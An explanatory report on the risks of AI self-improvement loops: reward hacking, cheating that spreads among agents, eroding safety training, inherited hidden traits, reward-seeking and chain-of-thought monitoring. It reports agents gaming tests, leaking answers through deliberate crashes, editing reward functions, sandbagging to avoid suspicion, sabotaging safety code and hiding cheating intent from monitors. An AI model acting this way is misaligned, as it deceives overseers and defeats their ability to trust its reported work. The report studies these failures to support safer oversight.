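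This kind of access can reveal problems that a company has missed. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to 21 July 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the repairs.

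## Do unsupervised agents get better at the task or at gaming the score?

When nobody checks the results, a self-improvement loop keeps whatever scores highest. A higher score may mean an agent does the task better, or that it has found a way to score well without doing the task (reward hacking). Earlier examples of reward hacking include the model that learned to answer 1 to every maths problem, the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that disabled a test of its honesty, and the PostTrainBench agents that trained models on test questions.

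### Why selection favours flaws

Any score has two parts:

score = quality + error

Quality is how well the work does what people wanted. Error is everything else that moves the score, such as luck, a missing test or a judge's taste for long answers. A loop that keeps the highest score favours both parts at once. If they vary independently and follow bell curves, a version that scores s points above average is really better than average by only about

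s × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. With standard deviations of 3 points for quality and 4 for error, a version that leads by 10 points is on average 3.6 points better, and the other 6.4 points are error.

Retesting a version filters out lucky scores, but a version that exploits a flaw in the checker scores well every time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to make an exploit common, even if nothing in the system has detected the flaw. Checker errors do harm when they favour some versions over others, whereas an error that adds the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. A wider search is more likely to find rare exploits. If one version in 1,000 contains an exploit, a loop that tries ten versions has about a 1% chance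 of finding one, and a loop that tries 1,000 has about a 63% chance.

This can happen when a loop trains weights, chooses among outputs or edits a prompt. Wahi describes a working system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at finding defects, which was its actual job, did not change.

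Through in-context learning, a model can read its earlier attempts and their scores, learn what the scorer rewards, and use that in its next attempt without any change to its weights.

### The 2024 experiments

In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise tweets to increase engagement, using simulated readers instead of people, and the tweets also became more toxic. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), a different group, class this increase in toxicity as a harmful side effect in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They asked whether a score could diverge from the quality it was supposed to measure.

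One experiment used 23 personal essays written for college applications, with the same model as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge graded the essay from 1 to 10 on a human-written rubric and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Hired readers with a background in the humanities then graded every version on the same rubric. Three readers graded each version, and no reader saw two versions of the same essay.

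With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the readers' and stayed there, while the readers' scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Another copy of the judge that saw each essay without the surrounding conversation gave scores close to the readers'. So the inflation came from the revision process, not just from using a model as a judge.

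The gap appeared when author and judge could see the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three shared rounds than with one. When one role saw more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant, though with 23 essays per setting the study could have missed a smaller one. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and readers liked its later essays better. People supplied the essays, the rubric and the number of rounds, and they found the problem only through a separate audit.

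In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues gave models tasks that the models could game. In one, the model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to falsely show research work as complete. After a low-scoring attempt, the model saw its reward, wrote a reflection on how to do better and tried again, with the earlier attempts, rewards and reflections still in its context.

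GPT-4o-mini never gamed this task in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did in 2% of the sequences with reflection. Extra tries alone can't explain the difference. Even if the true rate were 3 in 10,000, about the highest that fits no successes, ten separate tries would produce a success only 0.3% of the time. Other models went from almost never gaming the task to gaming it in up to 97% of sequences.

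These figures show that models can discover exploits by reflecting. Honest work couldn't score well here, so the figures don't measure how often a model would choose an exploit if honest work also scored well.

McKee-Reid and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the high-scoring attempts. In two of three training runs on attempts produced through reflection, the model very occasionally edited its own reward function in a task it had not practised. It never did so when trained on single tries. The experiment was small, but it shows one way an exploit found in context can pass into the model's weights.

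### Current models

Recent studies of revision have found results similar to the essay study's. In an experiment described by Chen and colleagues, nine models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. Fluency, style and terminology improved, but faithfulness to the original improved less, and less consistently. *COBALT* (2026) gave coding models feedback from deliberately wrong tests. The models could change only their code, not the tests, and even the latest ones showed a considerable amount of reward hacking.

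*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest recent test, with 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to get past this test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. In teams where the cheats arose naturally, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then controlled what the record contained:

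| Agents that cheated (%) | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

The weights were the same in every column. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid's results suggest that agents copy an accepted cheat both because its acceptance implies permission and because it shows them a method that works. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so approval matters, but most agents still copied the cheat.

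Some of these results apply directly to agents that learn from saved attempts. When the record presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier work, 72 of 84 agents copied it. On a second problem, where the record was empty, 70% of the agents that had already seen an accepted cheat broke the rule, compared with 32% of those that had seen only empty records. The effect mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, with 39% breaking the rule. An agent that stores whole attempts may therefore be more likely to cheat than one that stores short summaries, though these notes weren't written as long-term memory.

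Cheating spread even when a reviewing model caught it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record then cheated too. This suggests that a loop should delete rejected cheats from its context as well as label them. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

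People wrote the problems, the faulty tests and the rules, and in most of the experiments they planted the first cheat. The models may also rank differently in other settings. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### A solver that failed on purpose

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can build other agents. Each agent had 12 or 24 hours to write a solver, a program that uses a given language model to answer questions. The agent could try the solver on practice questions and see which answers were right. The final test used different questions.

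The researchers stored all the answers outside the agent's workspace. During the benchmark's development, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex got around this by writing solvers that crashed deliberately. The evaluation service returned the full error message after a crash, so the agent had the solver put a practice question and its answer into that message. It repeated this until it had the answers to all 591 practice science questions.

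The stolen answers didn't help on the final test. But if the practice score had been the only measure, the agent could have reached 100% without answering anything.

In the published results, an auditing model flagged five of 117 runs for cheating, and none of the five gained on the final test. GPT-5.3-Codex's flagged run on competition maths scored 1.7%, while its other two runs scored 25% and 38%. On SWE-bench, the flagged run scored 6% and the others scored 41%. Cheating may have replaced real development, or the agent may have cheated because its honest attempts were failing.

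Another experiment by Lu and colleagues makes the latter plausible. When they told models to exploit the evaluation, the models almost always refused. But when they withheld the access key that a solver needed to call its model, the models broke the rules in seven of eight runs. The tasks used by Vaid and by McKee-Reid and colleagues also made it impossible to succeed honestly. A self-improvement loop will probably create this situation often, because agents learn most from problems they can barely solve, and some problems chosen for that difficulty will turn out to be impossible.

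### How often current agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios in 11 environments with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The figures for Claude and Grok below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

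| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated (%) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1 each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8 |

Gray Swan's definition is broad. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

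Cheating rates differ nearly eightyfold among models on the market at the same time, which is good evidence that frequent cheating is not inevitable. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found no clear trend with capability in its cybersecurity tests and concluded that how developers train a model has a large effect. Differences in training may also help explain why, in the 2024 studies, the stronger model gamed essays less but stronger models gamed the checklist more.

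Training can also make models game the score more often. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two models from one family, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports the rates as 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained to reason using automatic checks on its answers. One pair of models is only suggestive evidence, but many self-improvement loops use this kind of training.

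Every model that AISI tested still tried to cheat at least some of the time. One model, given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. Asking models about their behaviour didn't reliably reveal cheating. They called it wrong less than half of the time, and their chains of thought often didn't mention it.

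A low cheating rate also gives less protection in a loop than in a single run. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 runs is 55%. If the cheat raises the score, the loop is likely to keep it.

### Choosing the best of 100

Suppose a loop makes 100 variants of an agent that scores 50 points on average. Every variant is as good at the task as the original, but scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. Two variants also get a fixed bonus by exploiting the checker. The loop keeps the variant with the highest score.

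| Points added by the exploit | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that an exploiting variant wins | 2% | 16% | 53% | 88% | 99% |

A variant that uses a small exploit often scores lower than a lucky honest one, since the highest score among the 98 honest variants averages about 62. Once the exploit adds more to the score than luck does, a variant that uses it comes first nearly every time, even though only 2% of the variants do.

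Now add a hidden test, made of new problems on which the exploit earns nothing. How much this helps depends on how the loop uses it. With a 20-point exploit, the results are:

| What the loop keeps | Chance that it keeps an exploiting variant |
| --- | --- |
| The highest visible score | 99% |
| The same winner, if its hidden score is above 50 | 49% |
| The same winner, if its hidden score is at least 60 | 2% |
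| The best hidden score among the top ten on the visible test | 20% |
| The best hidden score among all 100 | 2% |

Checking only that the winner also improves on the hidden test is a weak safeguard, because a useless variant scores above 50 by luck half of the time. Requiring 60 points is much safer, but it would also reject half of the variants that are truly 10 points better. Shortlisting by the visible test is risky because both exploiting variants almost always make the top ten. The chance of then picking one of them would be below 20% if the honest variants on the shortlist really were better than average.

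A 2% risk per round still adds up to a 64% chance over 50 rounds that the loop keeps at least one exploit, which later versions can inherit. Once the loop uses the hidden score to choose what to keep, measuring the real gain requires a third set of problems.

### Keeping a hidden test hidden

The calculation assumes that the exploit fails on the hidden test, but if the same model judges both tests, the exploit will probably work on both. However, the essay study suggests that even a fresh copy of that model can judge better than one that has followed the revisions.

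Agents may also find the hidden test. In *SCARCE* (2026), an agent fixing a known software bug reasoned that the hidden test probably came from the public fix, and that the project's files might already contain it. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in the realistic setting. New, unpublished problems avoid this, but someone has to keep writing them.

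Another approach is to plant exploits in tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. Efroni (2026) did this with command-line tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. This avoids relying on human reviewers or model judges, who can both miss cheating. A self-improvement loop could use such tasks to reject versions of the agent that use the planted exploits, although a version could pass them all and still use an exploit that nobody planted.

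## Does self-improvement weaken a model's safety training?

Before a company releases a language model, it usually trains the model to refuse harmful requests, tell the truth and respect the limits people set. A self-improvement loop can undo some of this safety training by accident. Most loops reward skill alone, so an agent's score doesn't drop if it becomes more willing to write malware as it gets better at writing code.

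### Refusals before and after

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that had changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the code that decides how often to call the model and what to do with its answers). They call the harmful side effects of these changes "misevolution". The clearest figures come from RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful code. In most rows, the rates of refusal and full compliance don't add up to 100%, because some responses do neither.

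| | Requests refused (%) | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Memory** (Qwen3-Coder-480B), before | 99.4 | 0.6 |
| after three rounds | 54.4 | 20.6 |
| after, with a warning not to treat memories as rules | 66.9 | 13.1 |
| **Workflow** (Qwen2.5-72B), before | 36.3 | 54.4 |
| after 20 rounds | 5.6 | 83.1 |
| after, with a safety reminder | 13.1 | 77.5 |

The memory agent spent its three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and summarising what worked. Its weights never changed, but with those summaries in its context it refused barely half of the harmful requests. Shao and colleagues compared it with an agent that had no memory, so they can't tell whether the content of the summaries made it refuse less often or whether any long text about getting code to work would have had the same effect.

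In another memory test, the researchers wrote 40 records of past work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In these records, a certain habit had earned high ratings. The models then faced a new case in which that habit would be harmful. One medical agent's records showed success with reassurance, so it told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Seven leading models acted against the interests of users or their employer in 71.8% of cases on average, but never did so without the records. Since the researchers chose the records, this rate shows how easily memory can mislead a model but doesn't measure how often it will. They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent behaved well until about round 60. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it.

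For the workflow test, an automatic search looked for the arrangement of model calls that scored best on programming exercises. It chose a harmless-looking one in which the model writes three solutions and a final step combines them. That step tended to favour the most detailed solution, and harmful code is more detailed than a refusal. If the model had an independent 36.3% chance of refusing on each attempt, it would refuse all three times only 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% refusal rate that Shao and colleagues measured. Attempts at the same request tend to resemble one another, so this can't be the full explanation. But the calculation shows that an agent can become much more dangerous even if the model inside it is as cautious as before.

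Changes to the weights also made models less safe. Several versions of Absolute Zero, which trains on coding problems it writes itself, gradually became less safe. An agent that operates a computer stopped reliably avoiding phishing sites and began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused. Extra safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

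That model began as a base model, so it had little safety training to lose. Shao and colleagues also compared each model only with its own earlier version. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had already found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2024) that fine-tuning on harmless data chosen by people can weaken refusals. So the cause may be further training in general, whoever writes the data.

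The tool tests have a similar limitation. Eight models each worked through 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair led the agent to write a reusable tool, such as one for unpacking archives. The second made careless use of that tool dangerous, for example by supplying an archive built to overwrite system files. Agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Shao and colleagues also hid malicious code in popular public projects and offered these to agents as new tools. The most careful model refused 7.3% of them, or 69.0% when the prompt told it to check for safety first. A self-improvement loop could spread these weaknesses, but a new agent might have them too.

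*SEABench* (2026) criticises the whole study for not showing whether particular failures came from self-improvement or from chance or other causes. It offers a longer-running test designed to do this for agents with frozen weights. The memory result has some independent support, though. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also reports that safety declined as agents with frozen weights gathered experience, including household agents that had practised only on harmless tasks.

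In Shao and colleagues' experiments, people supplied most of the tasks and tests and set the number of rounds. The loops included no audit of behaviour, so without the researchers' separate safety tests, the only visible change would have been better performance.

### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

An agent can drift away from its training without encountering anything harmful. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models to use a coding tool on maths problems, then let them build up a history of simple problems that rarely needed the tool. After each of five rounds, they tested the models on hard problems.

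| Before → after five rounds (%) | Used the tool | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2 → 24.8 | 54.8 → 50.3 |
| Trained on examples of tool use | 59.2 → 28.7 | 62.4 → 49.0 |
| Rewarded for tool use | 57.3 → 17.2 | 59.2 → 45.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6 → 47.1 | 32.5 → 25.5 |

The scoring explains the drift. Agents lost half a point more for using the tool than for reasoning without it, and a correct answer earned 1.2 points on a simple problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using only if it raised the chance of success by at least 42 percentage points on a simple problem, or 10 percentage points on a hard one. The agents correctly learned that the tool was not worth using on simple problems, but wrongly applied this to hard ones.

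Han and colleagues also trained a model not to collude, then had eight copies of it decide each round whether to collude. Colluders gained 20% if enough copies colluded and lost 20% otherwise, while the others neither gained nor lost. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion spread. In one run that needed four, five copies colluded in the first round, then seven, then all eight. When six or eight were needed, collusion often almost disappeared by the last round. The same model could move towards its training or away from it, depending on whether collusion was rewarded at the start.

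Han and colleagues conclude that alignment, meaning behaviour in line with what people intended, is fragile, but their third experiment is more encouraging. Copies of a model bargained for higher or lower values, depending on their assigned role. A version trained to keep to its role did so fairly consistently for six rounds, while Qwen and GPT-4.1-mini without that training increasingly abandoned theirs.

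### Traits that nobody rewarded

A loop can strengthen a trait that its score ignores if the trait is more common in successful attempts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If each attempt passes on its traits unchanged, the equation is

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z measures the trait in an attempt, and w is how strongly training reinforces that attempt. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when z and w tend to rise together.

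Suppose a coding agent skips a safety check in 20% of its attempts. Skipping saves time, so these attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If the next version imitates only the successful attempts, it will skip the check in 23% of its attempts. If the success rates stay the same, the share of attempts that skip the check will pass 60% after ten rounds of imitation and 90% after twenty.

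Someone who read the training data could notice the skipped checks, but other traits can pass through data that show no sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned the original model on them. The fine-tuned model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers written by a model that had learned harmful behaviour also passed on some of that behaviour, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

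The effect largely depends on the two models starting from the same weights. Suppose the "teacher" differs from the shared starting point by a small change in weights, d. On any set of inputs, its outputs then differ from the original model's by roughly Jd, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to changes in the weights. If a "student" at the same starting point takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. Comparing that direction with the teacher's own change gives

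d · (JᵀJd) = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and usually moves partly in the same direction, regardless of what the inputs are about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

Self-improvement loops often meet this condition. STaR, for example, repeatedly fine-tuned the original GPT-J on reasoning written by its later versions. A trait that appeared by accident in one version could reach the next through examples that look clean. The calculation covers only one small step, though, so it doesn't show whether the trait would grow, level off or fade over many rounds.

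A model that also sets its own reward can drift in many directions. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, asked a small Qwen model to score each of its answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and trained it using those scores as rewards. The prompts were mostly about the model itself and moral dilemmas. All 60 runs ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed human-like feelings. Other styles included writing like a loyal party member and declaring that the answer deserved full marks. Before this training, the model always identified itself as Qwen, but trained versions claimed other identities, including Llama-3 and the "Guardian Angel of China". Zhong calls this a toy project, and many of the models had learned to answer "yes" to everything, which makes their claims about feelings hard to interpret.

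### From cheating to wider misconduct

Self-improvement loops sometimes reward cheating, and a model that learns to cheat may also misbehave outside the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's real training process. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Standard safety training then improved its behaviour in conversation, but much of the misconduct in agent tasks remained.

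Whether cheating leads to wider misconduct seems to depend on how the model understands the cheating. When its training instructions allowed cheating in that setting, the model still cheated, but the wider misconduct mostly disappeared. This may be because a model that cheats against instructions also learns to be the kind of system that breaks rules.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeats the experiment with open models and finds a weaker effect, which varied with how the models learned about the cheats. In both studies, the researchers introduced the cheats deliberately. An agent in a self-improvement loop would have to find cheats without help, as agents in other experiments have done.

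### Learning to please the grader

A model can behave well because it is following its developers' intentions or because it has learned what its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores its attempts. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model act alike.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by fine-tuning two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

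| Promises broken (%) | Copy that learned the grader rewards finishing | Copy that learned the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's o3, early in training | 40 | 24 | 16 points |
| OpenAI's o3, late in training | 87 | 9 | 78 points |

By the late stage, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions more often chose the style they believed the grader preferred. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and the law, changed much less.

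These versions of o3 came from a training run without safety training, so the results don't describe the model that OpenAI released and are more relevant to a loop that rewards only skill. Learning to cheat also appears to strengthen the tendency to follow the grader's preference. gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted towards that preference by an average of 33 points, compared with 86 for a version that had learned to cheat on tests.

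The result may not hold for all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developer published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

How varied a training run is might matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it is very rare at first.

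Suppose a model makes 100,000 training attempts, divided evenly among the kinds of task it is given. With ten kinds, it gets 10,000 attempts to learn the habits that suit each one, but with 1,000 kinds it gets only 100. A model that works out what the grader rewards can practise that skill on all 100,000 attempts in either case. Variety can therefore favour learning to satisfy the grader, which is awkward for self-improvement because models that invent their own training problems need variety to keep learning.

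### Can good behaviour spread too?

Good behavior can also spread from one task to another. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. The models then almost stopped misbehaving in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on documents about how Claude should act, and why, also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Safety training that conveys reasons may therefore carry over to new tasks better than training on particular answers, though the researchers didn't test whether its effects last through a self-improvement loop.

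A loop could also be used to make models safer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on a smaller model and kept improving its scores on safety benchmarks. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

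This is good evidence that optimising for safety scores can produce real improvements. But people had already identified the ten problems and built ways to measure them. An agent can't work on a problem this way if nobody has noticed it, which is the main difficulty with hitchhiking and subliminal traits.

### Does readable reasoning help?

Another reason for optimism dates from the first self-training results in 2022. A model that improves through chains of thought writes its reasoning in human language, which it learned from human writing. That reasoning should be easier for people to inspect than the internal workings of a system that redesigns itself from scratch, and it may stay closer to human thinking.

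Reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour that its actions would hide. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's tests in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then deliberately made its solution worse because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A reviewer who saw only the score might have missed this.

But a chain of thought often leaves out what drove the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, the o3 versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of runs but wrote about the grader in 30–32%. These were counted separately, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much reasoning stayed hidden.

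Researchers can sometimes detect unwritten reasoning from a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, such unwritten reasoning increased during training. When researchers altered the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so this awareness was affecting what it did.

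Training can also make reasoning harder to read, as happened when DeepSeek-R1-Zero began to mix languages. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. A loop that always kept the highest-scoring version would have dropped that reward.

Penalising bad reasoning can make bad behaviour harder to detect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another's chains of thought during training on coding tasks. The monitor caught much more cheating than one that saw only actions. But when the researchers lowered the reward for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the trained model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and kept cheating.

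An unsupervised loop could easily recreate that pressure. If it rejects every version whose reasoning looks suspicious, it will keep honest versions along with any that cheat without writing about it. Reading chains of thought is therefore more reliable as an audit outside the loop, where the findings aren't used to choose which version survives. Someone still has to act on the findings, ideally by correcting the flaw that rewarded cheating.
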